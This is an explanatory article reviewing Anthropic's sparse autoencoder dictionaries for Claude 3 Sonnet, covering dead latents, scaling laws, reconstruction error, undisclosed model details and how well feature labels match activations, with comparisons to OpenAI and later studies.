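By January 2025, Anthropic had its own remedies for dead latents. Its new recipe adds a small penalty for each inactive latent that grows the further the latent falls below its activation threshold, which pushes all inactive latents slightly upward. The coefficient is only $3 \times 10^{-6}$ because nearly all latents are inactive on nearly every token. The team found this penalty extremely helpful. The recipe also sets the starting biases so that about 10,000 latents initially fire on each vector, regardless of dictionary size, which lets every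 latent receive gradients early in training. Anthropic still used scaling laws to choose learning rates and training steps.

### What "compute-optimal" meant

The scaling laws included the compute used for every latent, even the dead ones. A dictionary with 11.7 million latents and no dead ones would have needed only about 35% as much compute per step as the 34-million run. The 34-million run was therefore at best optimal for Anthropic's training recipe at the time. A recipe that kept more latents alive could have had a different best split of compute between latents and training steps.

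Training a 12-million-latent dictionary might not have given the team the same result. Latents start in random directions, and a wider dictionary gives training more starting points. Training may have needed some of the latents that died in order to find the ones that survived. With the old recipe, a narrower dictionary would presumably have lost some of its latents too.

Across the three dictionaries, the number of live latents grows roughly as total width to the power of 0.70, both from 1M to 4M and from 4M to 34M. With only three points and rounded percentages, this could easily be chance, and Anthropic reports using scaling laws to set the number of steps only for the largest run. If the pattern were real, and total latents grew as compute to the invented exponent of 0.55, a hundredfold increase in compute would give 12.6 times as many latents but only about 5.9 times as many live ones.

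The dead latents also show that loss is a limited measure of quality. Templeton and colleagues had found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have fewer dead latents, but their larger dictionaries had both lower loss and a much higher share of dead latents.

Gao and colleagues had a more basic objection to compute-optimal training, which they called "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Getting the lowest loss the budget allows makes sense for a language model, because people use its predictions, but an autoencoder is trained for its latents and its reconstructions are thrown away. A lower reconstruction error does not make the latents better, since a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily. They still fit a compute-optimal curve and found that reconstruction error followed a power law in compute, except for the smallest models.

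Gao and colleagues' alternative was to train each autoencoder until it stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew as the number of latents to the power of about 0.65. Total compute then grows as the number of latents to the power of about 1.65, so a hundred times the compute allows about 16 times the latents and 6 times the tokens. As in Anthropic's result, latents grow faster than tokens. Gao and colleagues pointed out that the trend can't last, since the number of tokens that give each latent a gradient would eventually approach zero. They also ran out of compute before they could train the 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence. In practice, they would aim for something between the two approaches.

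"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that the highest learning rate at which training converged fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If Sonnet's SAEs behaved the same way, the limit for the largest dictionary would be about 5.7 times lower than for the smallest.

For autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, with $k$ active latents per token, their fitted error has the form

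$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

With 50 active latents, the exponent $\alpha$ is about 0.18 and the floor $B$ is about 0.19, on a scale where always guessing the average vector gives an error of 1. Halving the part of the error above the floor would take about 46 times as many latents. Adding latents would not lower the floor, but allowing more of them to be active per token would. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and suggested that unstructured noise in the activations might explain it. They also found that larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and that the error for these models fell more slowly as the autoencoders grew.

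Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They estimated that finding them in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Their suggestions included using a mixture of experts, which would use only part of the dictionary on each token, and using the model's gradients to learn rare features from less data.

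### Curved features and misleading power laws

Even a live latent may not correspond to a new concept. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked how an ideal SAE would distribute its latents if some features were curved, multidimensional shapes, such as circles, instead of single directions. These shapes are called feature manifolds.

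Their model starts with ordinary features that are either present or absent. Each needs only one latent to capture it completely, so the best SAE with $N$ latents covers the $N$ most common features. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, a power law like those Anthropic and OpenAI observed.

An SAE can use many more latents on a curved feature. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and each latent covered a shorter arc. An SAE may therefore lower its loss by using more latents on a common circular feature instead of learning a rare concept.

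Suppose that the loss on a single feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents share it. In the best allocation, one more latent must be equally valuable wherever it goes, which gives a feature of frequency $p_i$ a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$.
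- If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and a growing share of latents goes to common features that the SAE already covers.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for instance, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In a simulation with a single curved feature and $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. The loss follows a smooth power law in both cases, so a clean scaling curve like Anthropic's is consistent with either.

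Michaud and colleagues left open whether real SAEs have this problem. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, where latent frequency falls with rank at a slope of 0.57 to 0.74. That conversion looks mistaken, because the slope in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, which their model does not allow. Estimates from the scaling laws of language models put $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34, but Michaud and colleagues consider that method highly speculative.

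They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause trouble. But when they let the points vary in distance from the center, as they would for a feature of varying strength, adding latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. They consider this probably the best argument that curved features do little harm in practice.

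They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope, because latents that share one small shape should have nearly identical directions, but they found few such latents. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a near-duplicate, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In one such dictionary they examined, the near-duplicate was always dead, and many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or letters. They wondered whether the SAE had begun to cover a curved feature with both latents before one died during training. SAEs with an L1 penalty on an image model had a larger share of near-duplicates. An L1 penalty does little to discourage copies, since two identical latents that split an activation between them incur the same penalty as one. The Sonnet dictionaries also used an L1 penalty, so even 11.7 million live latents might represent fewer distinct features.

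### Scaling studies from 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each fitted their scaling laws for a large model at a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. The benefit of extra width was high near the input, dropped in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through, where the exponent came within about 0.03 of the 0.18 that OpenAI had found at the same relative depth in GPT-4. If Sonnet resembles Gemma, Anthropic's choice of the middle layer placed its dictionaries where extra latents help less.

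The shape of the activations predicted this variation better than depth did. In the larger Gemma model, a measure of how far the activations curve away from a flat surface explained 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes in which they varied the two independently. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest size tested. SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. The Gemma exponents describe this collection of SAEs rather than fully trained ones, because Google DeepMind did not train all widths for the same length of time.

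In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separately varied the number of training steps and the number of distinct vectors, which had changed together in Anthropic's sweep. They trained 96 SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B with between 16,000 and 128,000 latents, reusing a stored set of vectors up to 128 times. Reconstruction improved quickly as the set grew and then leveled off, after which repeating old vectors worked almost as well as adding new ones. Reusing vectors cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. Automated interpretability scores also held up, but they ran each configuration only once, so the study has no error bars.

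In the longest runs, the number of different vectors needed roughly doubled each time the dictionary doubled, from 20 million for the smallest to 160 million for the largest. This supports the assumption by Templeton and colleagues that data needs grow in proportion to the number of features. It also fits OpenAI's expectation that the slower growth in training tokens would eventually have to end. The results amount to about 1,200 different vectors per latent. At that rate, a dictionary of 34 million latents would need about 40 billion vectors, but this estimate extrapolates to a dictionary 256 times wider than any that Koriagin and colleagues tested.

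## What the dictionaries leave unexplained and what Anthropic withheld

None of the three dictionaries reconstructs Sonnet's activations exactly. Templeton and colleagues report that each explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. They give only this shared figure and do not say how much better the largest dictionary did.

### What 65% of the variance means

The variance is the average squared distance between an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. The unexplained fraction compares the reconstruction error with it:

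$$\text{fraction unexplained} = \frac{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

A dictionary that always output the mean would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. Because the score uses squared error, it understates the error's relative length. The square root of 0.35 is about 0.59, so at a score of 0.35 the error vector can typically be 59% as long as the vector being reconstructed.

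*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons for imperfect reconstructions. Researchers may be bad at training SAEs, or may allow too few active latents per token. Part of the signal may be dense, meaning that it involves many directions at once, which an SAE would systematically miss. Or the basic assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong. Poor training certainly explains part of the error for Sonnet, since the L1 penalty shrinks activations and most features in the largest dictionary were dead. More compute and better training methods would help with that, but they might do little about a dense signal or a wrong assumption.

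Variance is also a poor guide to importance, because it measures how much the activations vary along each direction without accounting for how the model uses that direction. Many language models produce huge values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, which attract attention to those tokens largely regardless of content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that, as a result, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten open models they studied lay along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly and so explains nearly all the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

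If the dominant direction has a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it correctly, the unexplained fraction of everything else is the reported unexplained fraction divided by $1-w$. Nobody outside Anthropic knows $w$ for Sonnet. If it were 0.5, a reported unexplained fraction of 35% would mean that the dictionary left 70% of the rest unexplained. Sonnet's case is probably milder than Qwen's, because a dictionary that captured a direction with 99.9% of the variance would explain at least 99.9% of the total, and Anthropic is unlikely to have described that as "at least 65%".

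One advantage of the L1 penalty is that the most important latents are more consistent between training runs. With TopK autoencoders, Delisle and Tan found that the latents whose removal most hurt the model often changed when they trained a new SAE, because several latents can combine in many ways to form the dominant direction. With a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which Anthropic used for Sonnet, at least 95% of the 50 most important latents recurred in all eight models in that comparison.

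### Running the model on the reconstruction

In a stricter test, which Bricken and colleagues had applied to their one-layer model, researchers run the model on the reconstruction alone, without the error. If the dictionary has captured what the model uses, the predictions should hardly change.

The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Researchers often convert it into a fraction of loss recovered, which *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) defines as

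$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole vector to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the original.

Templeton and colleagues give no such number for Sonnet. Anthropic had published some for small models a month earlier, including this row for the residual stream of a four-layer transformer:

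| $\lambda$ | Active latents per token | Reconstruction error (normalized) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |

With the same coefficient and dictionary size, the figure was 92.9% for an MLP layer in a four-layer model and 96.4% for the MLP layer in a one-layer model. Replacing the residual stream is a harsher test than replacing one MLP layer's activations, because the stream carries everything earlier layers have computed.

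A dictionary can score 90% even when its reconstruction makes the model's predictions much worse. Setting the residual stream to zero leaves the model almost unable to predict text, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is very high and even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the gap between it and the original loss. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss after zeroing is 12 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3. The dictionary then recovers 90% of the loss, but the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) has fallen from about 14% to 5%.

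Gao and colleagues proposed a more natural measure, the pretraining compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as the original model does when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction. When they substituted the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss by the older measure. A dictionary can therefore score almost perfectly on the older measure while losing an improvement that took nine tenths of the training compute to achieve.

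Sonnet's 65% can't be converted into a figure of this kind. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law linking reconstruction error to the increase in loss, but only among autoencoders of different sizes with the same number of active latents. The two measures diverge in other comparisons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for every layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Allowing more active latents barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's performance on the reconstructions. In the residual stream, performance dropped markedly between layers 2 and 4 and then recovered gradually, though the variance explained stayed substantial throughout the network.

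Anthropic's steering experiments don't measure the effect of the reconstruction error either, because they add the error back unchanged. Keeping the error is sensible when testing one feature at a time, but it can hide how little a dictionary explains. Anthropic had made a similar point about another group's work on circuits, which counted the errors as components of the model. Under that approach, a dictionary with no latents would give a very sparse circuit made up entirely of errors that nobody can interpret.

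### Are the errors worse than noise?

In March 2024 the researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether reconstruction errors do more harm than their size would suggest. He used open SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and about 2 million tokens of text. He replaced each activation vector with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. He then used KL divergence to measure how far each substitute moved the model's next-token probabilities from the original ones. This measure can reveal damage that doesn't show up in the loss, because the probabilities of all the other tokens may change while the correct token's probability stays the same.

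Gurnee found that the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Shrinkage did not explain the gap, which remained when he replaced only one token's vector. He called the errors pathological because they suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model uses and that lowering reconstruction error might not make them more faithful.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A uniformly random step goes largely in directions the model hardly uses, so we would expect it to do less damage than an SAE's error. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and stepped along the difference between them. Steps along the difference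 between two real activations, which is a mixture of feature directions if activations really are sums of them, gave very similar results.

The errors no longer looked pathological against this baseline. At layer 6, SAEs with various numbers of active latents changed the predictions about as much as the new random steps did, though the match varied considerably between layers. This is only partly reassuring, because if an SAE's error does roughly as much damage as a random mixture of things that matter to the model's output, the part the SAE misses is unlikely to be harmless noise. After an initial plateau, the damage also grew with the length of the step, and Sonnet's errors may be long.

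### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They recorded about 247,000 activation vectors and fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error on each vector from the vector itself. On new vectors, the map typically predicted about half of the error (15% to 72%, depending on the SAE). It would have predicted none if the errors were random noise. Linear fits predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation.

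A linear map split the error into a linear part, which it could predict, and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part suggests that the SAE mostly fails to learn large regions of the activation space. Shrinkage would also contribute to the linear part, because a reconstruction that is too short leaves an error pointing along the original vector. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original vector, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. The study used TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which suffer less from shrinkage than Sonnet's did, so the linear share may well be larger for Sonnet.

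The nonlinear part is more worrying for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with larger dictionaries. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active latents held fixed. Only the linear part shrank, so it presumably contains the concepts that a larger dictionary would learn. In some other layers the nonlinear part also fell somewhat, though they had fewer SAEs to compare there. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

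They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error. The SAE for the nonlinear part did modestly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained against 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both parts still raised the model's loss, each roughly in proportion to its size.

Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents to use on each vector, while keeping the dictionary's directions fixed, reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear part. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the model helped more, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

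If Sonnet behaves similarly, larger dictionaries would recover only part of the 35% that its dictionaries leave unexplained. This fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's reconstruction error has a floor that more latents would not lower. Templeton and colleagues believed they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, but that shortfall would then account for only some of what is missing.

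Newer designs have reduced the error but have not eliminated it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports lower reconstruction error at nearly the same sparsity in all eight of its main comparisons with existing SAEs. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the remaining error by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

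### What Anthropic kept back

Researchers could do most of this work on errors because other groups had published their dictionaries. Besides Gemma Scope, He et al. list later collections for Llama and Qwen models. OpenAI released its code, autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for the latents of its GPT-4 autoencoder.

Anthropic released much less. Templeton and colleagues say that Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons" and name three consequences for the paper:

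- It does not report the size of the model.
- It leaves the units off certain plots.
- It uses a simplified tokenizer instead of Sonnet's real one.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" does not say which reason applies to which decision. It also does not announce a release of the dictionaries' weights or the activations used to train them, and no later release is known. Publishing the weights would have revealed the number of dimensions in Sonnet's residual stream, since each decoder vector has one number for every dimension.

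Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the missing loss figure. Competitors could learn very little about the model's size from the fraction of loss recovered or the share of pretraining compute, and OpenAI published both for GPT-4.

Anthropic did publish an online browser where anyone can look at individual features and text that activates them. The text comes from two standard public datasets, The Pile (without its "books3" portion) and Common Crawl, rather than the internal dataset. The example images are hand-picked, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Neither the text nor the dictionaries' training data includes chat-format conversations.

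According to a commenter on the forum post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, the browser offers 1,000 randomly selected features from each dictionary. Readers can use this sample to judge how interpretable a typical feature is without relying on the examples Anthropic chose for the paper. The sample is no use for finding a particular feature, because its 3,000 features are about one in 13,000 of the latents in the three dictionaries.

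Anthropic invited developers to apply for a "Beta Steering API", which let some outsiders steer a subset of Claude's internal features. It warned that it could not admit everyone and might change or end the service at any time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* describes the same package of feature access, documentation and sample code. Neither the invitation nor the article mentions access to the dictionaries' weights or to Sonnet's activations, which outsiders would need to measure the reconstruction error.

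### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's width, so nobody outside the company can say how large the dictionaries are relative to the activations they describe. Robert Huben, a co-author of the 2023 project by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated the ratios in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. He assumed that Sonnet had GPT-3's architecture, with about 12,000 numbers per token, and got 83, 333 and 2,833 latents per dimension for the three dictionaries. His own team had mostly used a ratio of 2, and Anthropic's 2023 study had focused on a ratio of 8.

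For a lower bound, Huben started from a prediction market's estimate that Claude 3 Opus, the larger model, had one to two trillion parameters. He took one trillion as the limit for Sonnet, which implies a width of at most 30,000 if the model has GPT-3's proportions and 96 layers. A commenter guessed that Sonnet was closer in size to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose width is about 8,200. The ratios then come out as follows, with the last row calculated from the commenter's guess:

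| Assumption about Sonnet | Width | 1M dictionary | 4M dictionary | 34M dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huben's upper limit | 30,000 | 33 | 133 | 1,133 |
| Same width as GPT-3 | 12,000 | 83 | 333 | 2,833 |
| Same width as the 70B Llama | 8,192 | 128 | 512 | 4,096 |

The ratios for the largest dictionary overstate its useful size, because about 65% of its latents were dead. If Sonnet were as wide as GPT-3, the dictionary would have about 975 live latents per dimension. Even the lowest estimated ratios are far higher than those most groups were using, so Huben's main point holds despite the uncertainty.

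Judging how complete the dictionaries are is much harder. The discussion under Huben's post produced three rough estimates of how many features a 70-billion-parameter model might need:

- About 8.5 million, if an SAE needs roughly as many parameters as the model it describes.
- About 67 million, if the number of things a model can know grows with the square of its width.
- About 500 million, if the model has memorized 6 billion bits of information and each feature accounts for 12 of them.

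The 11.7 million live latents in the largest dictionary would be more than enough on the first estimate, about a sixth of the total on the second and about 2% on the third. All three estimates are guesses that rely on a further guess about Sonnet's size. Knowing the true size would remove that second guess, but it wouldn't settle which rule is right. Because the plots omit units, outsiders also can't calculate how much compute a more complete dictionary would take, and they have to trust Anthropic's estimate that finding every feature in every layer would take more than training Sonnet did.

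The simplified tokenizer makes more detailed checks harder. Anthropic's counts of active and dead latents are based on tokens, but readers do not know exactly how Sonnet divides text into tokens. The highlighting in the browser may also not match the units the model processed.

Many simple experiments are impossible without access to Sonnet and its dictionaries. Huben asked Anthropic to search a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot how strongly the bridge feature responded each time. He also wanted to know how often a token activates any feature above half of that feature's maximum. Both tests need only Sonnet's activations and the encoder, and Huben thought they would be quick, but only Anthropic could run them.

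Lack of access also leaves disagreements unresolved. Huben could not find counterparts in the largest dictionary for many of the smallest dictionary's safety-related features. A commenter replied that Anthropic's published list was probably not exhaustive. The commenter was 80% confident of finding at least some of the missing counterparts with Anthropic's internal map of the features, but had no access to it.

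## Whether features match their labels

People can only read a dictionary once they have attached labels to its latents, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "brain sciences". A label can fail because the feature also fires on unrelated text, or because it stays silent on text that the label describes. In a July 2024 update, Anthropic defined a measure for each problem:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept is present} \mid \text{feature fires})$$

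$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{concept is present})$$

Outside this literature, specificity in this sense is usually called precision, and sensitivity is called recall. A feature that fired only on the words "Golden Gate Bridge at sunset" would be perfectly specific to the bridge but miss nearly every mention of it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* measures specificity in some detail but hardly measures sensitivity.

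### How specific four features are

In 2023 the team could test its Arabic feature by calculating how likely a piece of text was to be Arabic script. No such rule can tell whether a passage is about brain science, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus judge the text. They chose four features with straightforward labels:

- **Golden Gate Bridge**, from the 34M dictionary.
- **Brain sciences**, also from the 34M dictionary, which fires on neuroscience books and courses, psychology, cognitive science and related philosophy.
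- **Transit infrastructure**, from the 1M dictionary, which fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes.
- **Monuments and popular tourist attractions**, also from the 1M dictionary, which fires on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge, among others.

For each feature they drew about 1,000 activations from the data used to train the dictionaries. Opus then scored how well the label fitted the text:

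| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The label is only vaguely related to the passage, or relates to a part far from where the feature fired |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the text where the feature fired, or relates to text nearby |
| 3 | The label cleanly describes the text where the feature fired |

Opus rated the labels highly consistent with the text wherever a feature fired strongly, but scores fell as activations weakened. For example, the bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, and the transit feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. The authors checked some of Opus's scores by hand. They chose the four features for ease of scoring and caution that the sample isn't representative.

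Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weak activations score low. An activation's strength might represent how likely the concept is to be present, or how central an example of it the text is. The SAE might fail to separate features cleanly. Directions that are not quite perpendicular might interfere with each other inside Sonnet. The label might also be slightly wrong, which would show up most in borderline cases.

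If activation strength encodes confidence, the weak activations are working as they should, but if they come from a fault in the SAE, better training could fix it. There is some evidence for a fault. Anthropic had found that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error, so many weak activations apparently contribute little to the reconstruction.

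OpenAI's results also suggest that the ReLU design is partly responsible. Gao and colleagues used a program to summarize latents from GPT-2 small as sets of short token patterns. In dictionaries of the same size with similar numbers of active latents, the patterns accounted for a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. They took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations, because TopK sets small activations to zero. But they wrote that even with TopK, a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

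### Whether the bridge feature deserves its name

Most of a feature's activations are weak, so its label fits the average activation much less well than it fits the top examples. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Huben pointed out that when the bridge feature is active, the text is typically irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. He estimated by eye from the published plot that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. In his view, naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

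Low specificity is hard to avoid for a rare concept. If, to use invented numbers, one token in a million is about the bridge, and the feature fires on 90% of those tokens and weakly on one in 100,000 of the others, then in ten million tokens it will fire correctly nine times and falsely about 100 times. Its specificity will be about 8%. Huben's estimate is therefore compatible with a feature that seldom fires but rarely misses the bridge.

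How much a mismatch matters depends on how the feature is used. Huben accepted that the bridge label works at the very high activations used in steering experiments. Monitoring is harder, for example if someone wants to shut a system down whenever Sonnet's feature for errors in code fires. Huben argued that this would cause too many false alarms, and that raising the threshold would miss some real errors.

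Templeton and colleagues had a partial answer in the paper itself, which is that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behavior. They therefore did not worry much about low scores for very weak activations. One of Huben's co-authors on the 2023 project made a similar point in the comments and proposed weighting activations by strength:

$$\text{weighted specificity} = \frac{\text{sum of activations on text about the bridge}}{\text{sum of all activations}}$$

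In an invented example, 10% of a feature's activations are on text about the bridge, with an average strength of 0.8, and the other 90% have an average strength of 0.1. Weighting by strength raises the share about the bridge from 10% to 47%, but just over half of the feature's total activity is still unrelated to its label. The same commenter noted that small activations affect the model's predictions, though less than large ones. The model may also combine them in later computations, so a label that fits only the strong activations explains only part of what the feature does.

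Huben replied that it might help to hide every activation below about half of a feature's maximum, so that researchers would see only the concepts that were strongly present. Whether this leaves enough to work with depends on how often any feature activates that strongly, a figure he had asked Anthropic for. He also suggested that the feature browser show what percentage of activations each group of examples represents. The browser samples from evenly spaced ranges of activation strength, so the rare strong activations take up much more of the page than their share of the total.

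Other readers had doubts about individual features. The examples for a feature labeled "Rwanda" show it firing on descriptions of the country but apparently not on the word "Rwanda". A feature for Margaret Thatcher fires strongly on some parts of her name and weakly on others, for no obvious reason. The Abraham Lincoln feature fires consistently across different spellings and splits of his name. Some of the oddities may come from the paper's simplified tokenizer. The Rwanda label may also be only roughly right. Templeton and colleagues say that many country features fire on descriptions of the country as well as on its name.

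### One concept in several languages and in pictures

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of all the ways a concept can appear in text. Templeton and colleagues had no such sample, so they ran a basic check. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every language they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

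The sentences that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature share almost no words, so the feature can't simply be detecting a particular string of letters. All four example features also fire on relevant images, even though the team trained the dictionaries only on activations from text. Sonnet probably represents pictures of the bridge and written references to it along a shared direction.

The feature for code errors is also fairly abstract. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Division by zero and invalid inputs to a function activate it too. "Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests that many other features represent particular kinds of errors, and does not claim that this one covers them all.

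This is good evidence that some features represent abstract concepts, but it is weak evidence about their sensitivity. The opening sentence of an encyclopedia article refers to the Golden Gate Bridge very clearly, and a feature might fire on every such sentence yet miss most passing mentions.

### When the concept is present and the feature is silent

Anthropic tested sensitivity properly two months later. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rate how relevant each of the four concepts was to each snippet, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then checked whether the matching feature fired on the highly rated snippets. The test was lenient because any activation above zero on any token counted as a detection.

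The features mostly did not fire, even on snippets that Claude had rated 9 or 10. The brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage, rated 10, on how scar tissue inhibits axon growth in the central nervous system. The transit feature did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel boring, and the tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat. The snippets contained too few references to the Golden Gate Bridge to test the feature for it.

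These features ranked somewhere in the top 0.1% to 10% of their dictionaries for sensitivity to their concepts, but other features did much better. The one that fired on the most brain science snippets seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of human subjects, and the researchers could not interpret the most sensitive one for transit. Tourist attractions were the only concept for which they found a feature that fired on every snippet rated 9 or higher, and that feature missed some lower-rated snippets.

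A feature may miss relevant text because several features share a topic. When the researchers looked at text that the brain sciences feature had missed, they found another feature that tends to fire very close to the word "brain". If features do share topics, one feature's sensitivity doesn't measure how well the whole dictionary represents a concept. But the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept by combining interpretable features. They thought the dictionaries might not capture the breadth of Sonnet's knowledge of these topics.

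The results are a reason to distrust broad labels. Gao and colleagues had warned of an "illusion" of interpretability, in which a label is too broad but still fits every example a person checks. They describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" matches all of its activations and scores well on a common automated test, although the feature does not fire on most uses of the word. They expected the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific.

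A low score on Anthropic's July test could therefore mean that the feature is unreliable or that its label is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to separate these possibilities by not using labels at all:

1. They collected 15 short snippets on which a feature fires, including the ten strongest.
2. They gave the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, without any description of the feature, and asked it to write ten similar ones.
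3. They ran the new snippets through the model and recorded the share on which the feature fired.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents from Gemma Scope. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new snippets or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the snippets were fair tests, human annotators compared 62 snippets that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature. The annotators rated 79% of these snippets indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for text that had activated the feature.

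Tian and colleagues' results are easy to reconcile with Anthropic's because the two groups tested different things. Tian and colleagues used text written by GPT-4.1-mini that closely resembled a feature's own examples, whereas Anthropic looked for everything a person would include under the label. Features seem fairly reliable on the narrow pattern in their examples, but the names people give them often cover much more. "Brain sciences" might reasonably summarize where that feature fires but not predict well where it will fire next.

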